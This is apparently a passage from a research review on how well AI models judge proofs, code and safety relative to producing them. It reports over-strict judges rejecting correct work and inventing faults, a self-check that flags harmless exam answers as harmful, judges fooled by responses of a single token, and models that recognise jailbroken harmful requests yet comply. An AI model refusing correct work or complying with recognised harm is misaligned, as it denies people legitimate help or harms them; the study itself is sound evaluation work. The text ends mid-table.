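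Judges may also accept familiar work more readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. This fits the prediction in an earlier section that a judge will wrongly reject more steps when it has to follow an unfamiliar route, but a preference for its own style would produce the same result. Gemini was also worst at catching mistakes in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was worst at catching mistakes in Gemini's solutions too, so favouritism can't be the whole explanation.

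The amount of reasoning and the wording of the task both affected how well models judged proofs. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 with little reasoning and 75 with a lot, where the score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on right and wrong steps. Taking a majority vote over many quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 52% when asked for the first wrong step, and 66% when it judged every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected.

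### Grading whole proofs

A judge that performs well on average can still fail when correct proofs are rare. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, wanted to use GPT-5 to grade attempts at two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USAMO, the United States mathematical olympiad. The weaker model GPT-OSS-120B had written 24 proofs for each problem. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution for reference did not fix this, and neither did taking the majority of five verdicts.

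GPT-5 judged 41 of the 48 proofs correctly (85.4%), but every proof it accepted was flawed. If one proof in 100 had been valid and GPT-5 had recognised all the valid ones, then at the same false-acceptance rate, a mathematician reading the accepted proofs would still have found about 14 flawed ones for each valid one. Mahdavi and colleagues did not have GPT-5 attempt the two problems itself, so the result isn't evidence of a reverse gap.

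Their other experiments show that a change of instructions can be enough to turn a judge that accepts many wrong solutions into one that rejects most right ones. They gave Qwen3-30B three different sets of instructions and tested it on solutions to problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions reached the right answer. Qwen3-30B accepted 75% of these with general instructions, but only 16% with instructions from a system built to solve olympiad problems. The strict instructions did not make it better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, since J, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.21 with the general instructions and 0.07 with the strict ones. Some of the rejections may have been fair, because a right answer can follow from bad reasoning, but probably not most of them.

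On olympiad proofs, the strict instructions raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 18% to 58%, and the judge still accepted 87% of correct proofs. Instructions that make a judge useful for proofs can therefore make it reject many correct answers to ordinary problems.

Mahdavi and colleagues then trained the model to judge proofs. It became much better at judging them, but on the numerical problems it accepted 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67% with the same instructions before training. The share of accepted solutions that were right hardly changed. The researchers suspect the model mainly learned to be stricter and to notice missing justifications, and did not become much better at telling whether the mathematics was right.

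Benchmark scores can hide this kind of shallow judging. On one large collection of graded proofs, human graders had an estimated accuracy of 90.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.4%. But Mahdavi and colleagues reached 65.1%, higher than GPT-4.1's 61.4%, with a rule that looked only for the word "triangle" and a row of three dashes. Models often fail at geometry, and the models that wrote the best proofs tended to separate sections with dashes.

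In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had more control over the mistakes. They started from correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors that should lower the grade by a certain number of points on the official scale from 0 to 7. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. The study measured agreement between graders with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. The experts' kappa was 0.76. They gave identical grades 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

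No model agreed with the experts' grades as well as the experts agreed with each other. Even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, the models' agreement with the experts stayed below 0.70 under ordinary prompting. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Ospanov and colleagues point out that the judge then has to work out a solution as well as grade one. Several smaller models did better without the extra material because, when they had it, they failed to follow the reference solution and invented content.

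Most of the models that the researchers examined closely were too generous. Given the reference solution and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro graded 1.4 points too high on average, and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, 2.2 points too high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too strict. In a separate test on synthetic proofs, Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode off graded 1.5 points too high with the reference material and 3.4 points too low without it. So the same model can lean towards false acceptance or false rejection depending on whether it has the reference material.

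Ospanov and colleagues also improved the grades without changing the models. Their method has a model write a justification for each possible grade and then rate how fair each justification is, with more attention to the leading candidates. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. The lower figure in each case already used the most common of 16 ordinary grades, so the improvement did not come from asking more often alone. As in the previous section, the models seem to have had some grading ability that a direct question did not bring out. However, the test covers only six problems, and planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally.

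Access to a correct solution may matter more than a judge's capability. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested judges on 1,000 olympiad proofs with expert grades and found that a cheap model can be good enough when it has a reference solution and only needs to decide between pass and fail. That decision is easier than choosing among eight grades, and the reference lets the judge compare the proof with one known to be right. The finding is consistent with GPT-5's failures on the two hardest USAMO problems, where a reference solution did not help.

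Judges can also make mistakes by assuming that the statement to be proved is true. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, one problem asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement that was true in only one direction. Strong solvers gave a counterexample, but model judges marked them down for not following the instructions. Gemini 3 Pro gave one such solution 0.9 out of 1, even though it wrote that the solution showed better insight than the question. On another false statement, human graders gave zero to solutions that claimed to prove it, but model judges rewarded them. The first error is a false rejection and the second a false acceptance, and both could come from the same assumption. The solvers that found the counterexample did better than the judges, but the study does not establish that the same model solved the problem well and judged it badly.

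At research level, few of the proofs models write are correct, and there is no marking scheme to judge them against. In *LemmaBench* (2026), models tried to prove statements taken from recent mathematical papers and succeeded on roughly 7% to 12% of them. Human experts agreed with a model judge on 67% to 83% of the proofs it accepted. Because most of the proofs are wrong, even this level of agreement can require the judge to accept very few of the wrong ones. For example, if a judge accepts one proof in ten and a quarter of those are wrong, it has accepted fewer than 3% of the wrong proofs. The figures don't measure false rejections, because the experts checked only the proofs the judge had accepted.

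First Proof, another research-level test, does not use model judges. According to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), the mathematicians who created its questions also graded the proofs. The paper explains that such care matters because one false statement can make a whole argument unsound, even when every later step follows correctly from it and the proof looks sound on the surface.

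A less demanding compromise is to use problems that require a full solution but have a known final answer. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, first check the answer and then have GPT-OSS-120B check that the argument is complete. They cite earlier findings that models can approach human accuracy in judging proofs but may do worse on their own proofs. Their two-part check was 93.5% accurate on 200 solutions. They measured this by comparing its verdicts with GPT-5.4's and resolving the disagreements by hand, so they would have missed any mistake that both models made.

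### Measured error rates

Gupta and Joshi's synthesis includes results from Cai and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected some correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model also rejected some correct answers, and it accepted a third of the wrong ones.

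In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) report one of the most lopsided results in the synthesis. They tested two reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores, on about 1,500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. They altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. Nvidia's AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones.

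| Verifier and test | False rejections | False acceptances | Balanced accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 95% | Cai and colleagues |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 75% | Cai and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 39.2% | 2.0% | 79% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Llama-based reward model, GSM8K | 32.4% | 21.6% | 73% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
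| GPT-5, whole olympiad proofs | 14.3% | 6.3% | 90% | Pandit and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole olympiad proofs | 2.4% | 41.1% | 78% | Pandit and colleagues |

AceMath-7B-RM and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same balanced accuracy but make nearly opposite errors. AceMath's errors would matter less to a developer who can easily generate many attempts than to someone looking for a rare correct proof. However, the tests differ too much to rank the two models. Altered numbers in school problems are probably easier to spot than a subtle gap in an olympiad proof.

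AceMath's 39.2% also depends partly on the threshold that El Mansouri and colleagues chose for turning the reward model's scores into verdicts. A lower threshold would have accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Nobody tested whether the reward model could solve the problems, so its false rejections do not demonstrate a reverse gap, but they do show how strict a mathematical judge can be even on simple material.

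Error rates also depend on the solver's strength and the problem's difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhou and colleagues' *Variation in Verification* (2026), which tested judges that had no reference answer. As the solver became stronger, the share of its wrong answers that one judge caught fell from 68% to 17%. Judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers would show this pattern, since its own answer is often wrong on hard problems.

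A judge can wrongly accept a response that contains no mathematics. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested responses that consisted only of a punctuation mark or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, and acceptance rates reached 95.1% in the worst single cases. These errors have little to do with how hard it is to follow a proof, since the responses contain none.

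Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier is too strict or too lenient depends on what it checks and who built it. Rule-based checkers that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while language models mostly err by accepting incorrect ones, though AceMath is a clear exception. The section on oversight discusses which kind of error does more harm in training.

### Letting a proof assistant decide

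Proofs can be checked without a model judge. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every step must follow from the axioms by fixed rules. Checking the proof is mechanical, however hard it was to find. A formal proof is a certificate in the sense used in the theory section, and it gives a forward gap by design. The AI system AlphaProof used this approach to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

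When AI systems solved long-open problems in 2026, mathematicians likewise checked the results with proof assistants, expert readers or both, so they did not have to rely on a model's judgement.

Lean can certify only that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If that statement does not mean the same as the original problem, a flawless proof establishes the wrong thing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of formal problems and reported 4,833 defects or possible defects, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were trivially true, which made systems look better than they were, while others that were impossible to prove made them look worse.

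Using a model to do the translation brings back some of the uncertainty. One system in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis turns an answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, so roughly one in six was wrong. A failed proof attempt is also weak evidence against an answer, because a correct argument may be hard to write formally. Large parts of research mathematics are still difficult to express in Lean, which is one reason people and models continue to grade most proofs in ordinary language.

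For an important result, an expert can read the formal statement and its definitions and have Lean check the proof. Reading them still takes human judgment, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

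## Code reviewers that reject working code

Programmers can often find out whether a program works by running it. Code reviewers usually have to read it as well, because tests rarely cover everything the program should do and sometimes don't exist. Software companies now give much of this reading to language models, which rejected a large share of correct programs in several studies.

### Correct and buggy versions of the same program

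*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on over 700 short Python tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a description in plain English, a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to decide, without running any code, whether each program matched the description.

Jin and Chen tried three sets of instructions. The shortest asked only for "yes" or "no", and another also asked for a brief explanation. The longest asked the model to give a verdict, then explain any rejection and repair the program. The table compares error rates on HumanEval under the shortest and longest instructions, along with balanced accuracies calculated from the published error rates.

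| Model | False rejections | False acceptances | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% | 86% → 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% | 86% → 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% | 83% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% | 63% → 55% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% | 79% → 73% |

Every model became stricter, and GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 184 correct programs and accepted 19 buggy ones when it gave only a verdict. When it also had to explain and repair, it wrongly rejected 451 and accepted almost no buggy ones. It therefore rejected at least 14 more correct programs for each additional buggy one it caught. That trade-off might be reasonable for software in which a bug could kill someone, but few teams would accept it for routine work.

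Asking for an explanation but not a repair had mixed effects. GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval rose to 58.5%, but Mistral's fell slightly and its false acceptances doubled.

The rates also vary between runs. When Jin and Chen repeated the longest instructions in a later experiment, Claude's false rejection rate was 46.0% instead of 36.0%. Gemini's was 25.0% instead of 34.1%, no higher than when it gave only a verdict. The increases for GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral appeared again. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported even higher rates for GPT-4o, 47.6% for a verdict alone and 89.0% with an explanation and repair. There is good evidence that the longer instructions made GPT-4o stricter, but its exact error rates are uncertain.

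Asking for more thought made the verdicts worse. The instructions have the model give its verdict first, so the explanation comes too late to inform it. The model also has to give an explanation and a repair only after a "no", which may suggest to it that it should find something wrong.

The 2025 version of the study tested two sets of instructions that put analysis before the verdict. In one, the model listed what the description required and checked the program against each item. In the other, it described what the program should do and what the program did, then compared the two. The comparison cut GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 47.6% to 14.6%. The checklist cut them to 28.0%, but on MBPP it raised them from 36.3% to 51.7%. Since this version tested only correct programs, a judge that simply became more lenient would also have appeared to improve.

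### Imagined faults

Jin and Chen sorted the models' explanations for 4,190 false rejections by their main complaint. In 48.2% of them, the complaint was that the program's logic was wrong, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. In 14.1%, it was based on a requirement that was not in the description. Another 13.2% were about a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to", and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the description. Complaints about speed or style were rare, so the models were mostly wrong about what the program did or what it was supposed to do.

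Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for reviews whose explanation contradicted the verdict, and it found 61 among its own. In 93% of these, GPT-4o had rejected the program but then described it as correct. Gemini usually made the opposite mistake, approving a program and then describing faults in it.

One MBPP task, for example, asks for a function that counts the digits in a number. The buggy version removes digits one at a time until the number equals 12, when it should continue until the number is 0. A model correctly rejected this program and identified the faulty stopping condition. But it also predicted that the loop would stop too early for 11223305. Removing digits from that number never leaves 12, so the loop would run forever.

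The same task shows that a false rejection can be debatable. A program that removes digits until it reaches 0 gives the right count for 11223305 but reports that the number 0 has no digits. A reviewer could reasonably reject it for that, but Jin and Chen would count this as a false rejection. They acknowledge that a benchmark's correct program may reflect only one of several sensible readings of the description.

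Some MBPP descriptions are too vague to settle such questions. This may partly explain why all five models, when giving only a verdict, rejected correct programs more often on MBPP than on HumanEval. Claude, for instance, rejected 58.5% of them on MBPP and 26.2% on HumanEval. But vague descriptions alone can't explain why GPT-4o became so much stricter when the instructions changed, because the descriptions and programs stayed the same.

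### Running the program and its repair

Jin and Chen's remedy is a filter that tests the code. When a model rejects a program and proposes a repair, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o, then decides based on the results.

| Original program | Proposed repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and gives the same outputs | Overturn the rejection |
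| Passes | Fails | Overturn the rejection |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and let the model judge again, up to twice; if still unresolved, keep the rejection |

Averaged over the five models, false rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptances rose from 3.7% to 4.6%. False rejections also fell on MBPP, from 69.0% to 28.9%, and on QuixBugs, from 51.0% to 24.0%.

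This large improvement comes from the tests, not from better judgment by the models. The benchmarks' tests separate most correct programs from buggy ones, so a developer with those tests would hardly need the model's verdict. In both cases where the filter overturns a rejection, the original program has passed the tests. The repair contributes less, but comparing its outputs with the original's can reveal differences that the tests miss.

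Most developers have weaker tests than these, so the filter would let more bugs through for them. On QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, the average false-acceptance rate rose from 14.5% to 16.5%.

### Could the models have written the programs themselves?

Jin and Chen did not have the models write programs for the same tasks, so their results don't establish a reverse gap. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the most capable models now solve at least 95% of the tasks in both HumanEval and MBPP. If that holds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models, its balanced accuracy of 82% to 86% on HumanEval implies a reverse gap of about 9 to 13 points. Correcting for chance would widen the gap to between 24 and 32 points.

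The estimate is rough, and we can infer little from it about older or smaller models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Memorised solutions may also partly explain high scores on old public benchmarks, although a model that had memorised a benchmark's correct programs should also find them easier to recognise.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) came closer to a matched comparison. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge a program and then return a corrected version, or the original if it needed no changes. Tests could then score both the verdict and the returned program.

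When Cihan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 164 correct programs from HumanEval along with their descriptions, it accepted only 42.1% of them. Only 10.0% of the programs it returned failed the tests, so in at least 48% of cases GPT-4o rejected a working program and then supplied a working program for the same task. Because it could copy from the program it was given, this result is stronger evidence of poor judgment than of coding ability.

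The models had less help with a second set of 492 programs, which AI tools had written in early 2023. Of these, 258 were broken. GPT-4o judged 68.5% of the set correctly. It repaired 67.8% of the broken programs and broke 10.4% of the working ones, so about 78% of the programs it returned worked. Gemini judged 64% correctly, and by the same calculation about 70% of the programs it returned worked. The reverse gap is about 10 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Gemini, and both gaps would be larger after correcting for chance.

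This is some of the best evidence for a reverse gap in code, because the same model did both tasks on the same items. But repairing a program is a different task from writing one from a description, and a partly correct program can provide a useful start. Asking for the verdict too early also can't fully explain GPT-4o's strictness, since the required format put its comments before its verdict.

Solving the task again helps a judge less with code than with a maths answer, because after writing its own program, the judge still has to run both programs or work out by reading them whether they always do the same thing.

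### Tests on other programs and newer models

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge whether 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions were correct. They first removed problems with unreliable tests, including nine whose tests passed a function that did nothing. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge but still a poor one. It accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. In Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones.

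GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which were correct, compared with 28% of correct Java functions overall. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model, which would fit the idea that judges have trouble following an unfamiliar approach. But the human-written functions covered every problem, while the models' correct functions covered only the problems the models could solve, which were probably easier.

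A further experiment controlled for difficulty by making small changes to functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted. When the changes left a function's behaviour the same, such as renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another, GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. It caught most of the bugs that the researchers planted in other copies, including 97% of those in Python.

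Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of false rejections and found that in a third of them, the judges criticised statements that weren't in the function or complained that it lacked something it contained. Another 19% came from misunderstanding the code.

Code judges can also lean towards acceptance. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models judging their own test cases mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier work that verdicts on code depend on the model, the task format and the wording of the instructions.

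More recent models were also too lenient when they judged review comments instead of programs. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if comments on real code changes were technically correct, and let them search the project's files for evidence. GPT-5.5 accepted 97% of the correct comments but caught only 9% of the false ones. Claude Opus 5 accepted 99% and caught 12%. The best general-purpose model, GLM-5.3, caught 21%.

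A review comment usually claims that something is wrong with the code, so a judge that accepts false comments too readily can end up finding fault with code that works.

The test may exaggerate this leniency, though, because Pan and colleagues made 370 of the 435 false comments by altering correct ones. For instance, they changed "These imports are not used" to "These imports are used", or attached a comment to the wrong part of the code. Models sometimes noticed such an error, corrected it and then judged the corrected comment. The researchers gave credit for this only when the correction was explicit.

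Access to the project's files also creates new sources of error. In one case, a small model was about to reject a correct comment about an unused import because it could not find the import in the file. It had searched the version from before the change, and the change had added the import.

### CriticGPT and the cost of finding more bugs

OpenAI had already encountered the problem of invented bugs in 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise answers, mainly code. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from contractors, who added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of the altered programs.

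CriticGPT found many more of the added bugs than contractors paid to review the code did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than they did.

These results are connected, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance was best for training other models. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced by itself.

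McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who saw the critique agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating 24% of the time. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The critic helped find overlooked mistakes, but about three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating.

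### Reviewers in everyday use

A deployed reviewer does not have to give a verdict on everything, because it can stay silent when it is unsure. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how OpenAI used this freedom in the reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. They accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. The aim is to make comments for which this value is as high as possible:

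P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 10 units of effort, checking a comment takes 1, and a false alarm wastes another 2. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 25% chance of being correct. For a minor fault that would save only 2 units, the chance has to be above 75%.

OpenAI takes the opposite approach when it trains models to write code. The automated checks used in training can be oversensitive, because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single verifier used for both purposes could fail at both.

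The reviewer caught more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole project and could run code. By October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

The rates reported for other deployments are very different, partly because the studies count different things. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit, a popular commercial reviewer, in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) covers four tools on GitHub. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) gives an estimate for Google's AutoCommenter, and *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) gives a figure for the appliance maker Beko. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports a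 one-week trial of a security reviewer.

| Reviewer | What counted as success | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex reviewer | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| CodeRabbit | The developer accepted the comment in a reply | 36.4% |
| Four tools on GitHub | A model judged the comment valid and addressed | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| Google's AutoCommenter | Resolved | About 40% |
| Beko's reviewer | Resolved | 73.8% |
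| iCodeReviewer, on one production line | Developers accepted the comment | 84% for C/C++, 71% for Java |

None of these figures is a false-alarm rate. A developer may ignore a correct comment because the fault is minor, or change the code just to satisfy the reviewer. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* points out that marking a comment as resolved may mean only that someone closed the discussion. For comparison, people in the GitHub study addressed 60% of the comments from human reviewers.

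The CodeRabbit study is the most informative about false alarms because it recorded why developers objected. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to. In one case, the developer replied that the suggested change was already in the code. Among comments about how the program worked, developers rejected 35.8% as invalid, meaning wrong, redundant or outside the scope of the change. But these figures cover only the roughly 9% of CodeRabbit's comments that received a reply, and developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree.

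Tests on past code changes show how hard it is to reduce both kinds of error. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers designed to find every fault could report so many false ones that the real ones were hard to spot. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), none of eight models found more than 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. *SWR-Bench* (2025) examined 100 of the 1,101 false alarms from a reviewer built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many came from misunderstanding the surrounding code, and 13% came from not knowing the project's conventions.

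OpenAI's results include some evidence that judging code is easier than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer different amounts of reasoning and counted how many known faults it found. The reviewer found a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the computation that Codex had used to write the code. More reasoning mainly reduced false alarms. This shows that reviewing can take less computation than writing, but not that it is more accurate. The test also covered only faults that people had already confirmed.

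Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so it often reviews its own work. Developers acted on 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. Its accuracy also fell faster on Codex's code than on human code when it had less time to reason. Trębacz and colleagues consider it similarly effective on both, but we would also expect this difference if a model had more trouble seeing its own mistakes.

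Models have done much better at the narrower reviewing job of checking warnings from static analysers, programs that search code for suspicious patterns and often raise false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best model-based method separated real warnings from false ones with 93% to 94% accuracy on an industrial dataset. Most of the warnings involved only short pieces of code, and the analyser had already pointed to the suspected fault.

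## Safety judgments checked against behaviour and human labels

No test can prove that a reply is safe, so researchers have to use people's labels or another model's verdicts to decide both whether a model behaved safely and whether it judged correctly.

For harmful requests, the most direct evidence points against a reverse gap. One had seemed likely in safety (see the theory section) because an assistant can keep to clearly safe replies, while a judge cannot choose its cases.

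### Recognising a harmful request and helping anyway

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, believed they were the first to study the gap between models' safety judgments and their responses. They gave five open models 500 harmful requests written as jailbreaks. Each model classified the requests as harmful or not when acting as a judge, and responded to them when acting as an assistant. A GPT model then judged whether the responses were harmful.

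| Model | Right verdict, safe response | Right verdict, unsafe response | Wrong verdict, safe response | Wrong verdict, unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2% | 26.4% | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.4% | 57.2% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.4% | 78.6% | 2.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.0% | 79.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36.2% | 62.6% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

All five models recognised harm more often than they responded safely, with forward gaps of 14 to 79 points. Only Llama-3.1-8B often responded safely without recognising the harm, as it did in about a quarter of its safe responses.

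However, the design favours a forward gap. Ding and colleagues chose this kind of jailbreak partly because it often succeeds against assistants, so low behaviour scores were likely. All 500 requests were also harmful, so a judge that called everything harmful would score 100%. Qwen2.5-72B scored 100%, but the test can't show whether it recognised harm or would have flagged any request written in the same style.

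The models could still use their judgment to refuse harmful requests. Ding and colleagues instructed each model to check requests for harm, refuse if it found any, and otherwise help. They then tried seven kinds of jailbreak and measured the share of responses that contained no refusal phrase. With the instructions, the average share fell from 57% to 1% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 67% to 1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 5% for Gemma-2-9B. For DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, the share fell from 84% to zero on four kinds of jailbreak.

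Gemma needed both halves of the instructions, the check and the rule about what to do next. On two kinds of jailbreak, the share stayed above 80% when the researchers removed either one. Detecting harm was not enough to make the model refuse, which fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

The models also seem to have focused more on the underlying harmful request when judging than when responding. For Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, about a third of the words in that request were among the 15 most influential in the prompt when the model judged, compared with a sixth when it responded. In Bandyopadhyay's reading tests, by contrast, models attended less to the passage when they judged.

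### Harmless answers that the same model flagged

The same study contains evidence of a reverse gap on harmless material, although Ding and colleagues do not present it that way. For comparison, they tested an older defence in which a model checks its own response and replaces it with an apology if it considers the response harmful. They ran this check on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic and professional subjects.

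The check can remove answers but can't correct them. If the model's original answers stay the same, any fall in its exam score comes from right answers that it flagged as harmful. The last column below gives the smallest share of right answers that each model must have flagged.

| Model | Exam score | Score after the check | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 50% | 28% |
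| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 59% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 74% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 66% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 82% | 7% |

A right answer to an exam question is hardly ever harmful, so these are false rejections by the same model that gave the answer. Most of the models rejected a sizeable share of their own good answers when acting as judges, even though they behaved safely as assistants on nearly all of these questions.

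The wording of the check probably explains part of this. The criterion was whether the text "describes harmful behaviour", and a law question about theft does, even though answering it is fine. On school maths problems, where such topics are rare, five of the six models lost at most five points. Llama-3.1-8B lost 11, which is harder to explain by topic.

The check cut the share of Llama-3.1-8B's jailbreak responses that contained no refusal from 57% to 7%. With the same question, the model therefore caught most of the unsafe responses but also rejected at least a fifth of its correct exam answers. Whether a safety test shows a forward or a reverse gap depends heavily on how much of its material is harmless.

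### Classifying prompts and responding to them

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, in ten African languages and English. Each group of prompts is based on one local scenario. One scenario is about fake charities in the Congolese city of Goma, and its prompts include a harmless question about how to register a charity there and a harmful request for a fraudulent appeal for donations. Three native speakers labelled every prompt.

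The researchers tested some models as both classifiers and assistants. As classifiers, the models labelled prompts as safe or unsafe and received an F1 score averaged over the two classes. As assistants, they responded to the prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well they handled the risk. The researchers converted these ratings to a 0–100 scale.

Two sizes of AfriqueQwen3.5 seemed to show opposite gaps between judgment and behaviour. In the African languages, the 9B version had an F1 of 91% as a classifier, but its responses scored only 55 for safety. In English, the 4B version had an F1 of 42%, worse than guessing, but its responses scored 70. The two scales measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would not give the size of a gap.

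The 4B model's poor classification probably did not come from a lack of knowledge. Azime and colleagues trained it on prompts paired with suitable responses, with no classification examples, and its F1 in English rose to 82%. Practice in responding therefore improved its classification, whereas in Bandyopadhyay's experiments practice in one role did not carry over to the other.

Azime and colleagues also found many responses that were harmless only because they were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. Their ratings did not count these as safe handling. A test that checks only for harmful content would count them as safe, and could show a reverse gap in a model that had understood neither the request nor the question about it.

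### Judges that will not judge

Before choosing GPT-5.6 Sol, Azime and colleagues tried three models as judges of other models' responses. Many judgments failed or were blocked, even after up to three retries.

| Judge | Unsafe prompts, African languages | Unsafe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages | Safe prompts, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.8% | 62.9% | 10.8% | 3.4% |
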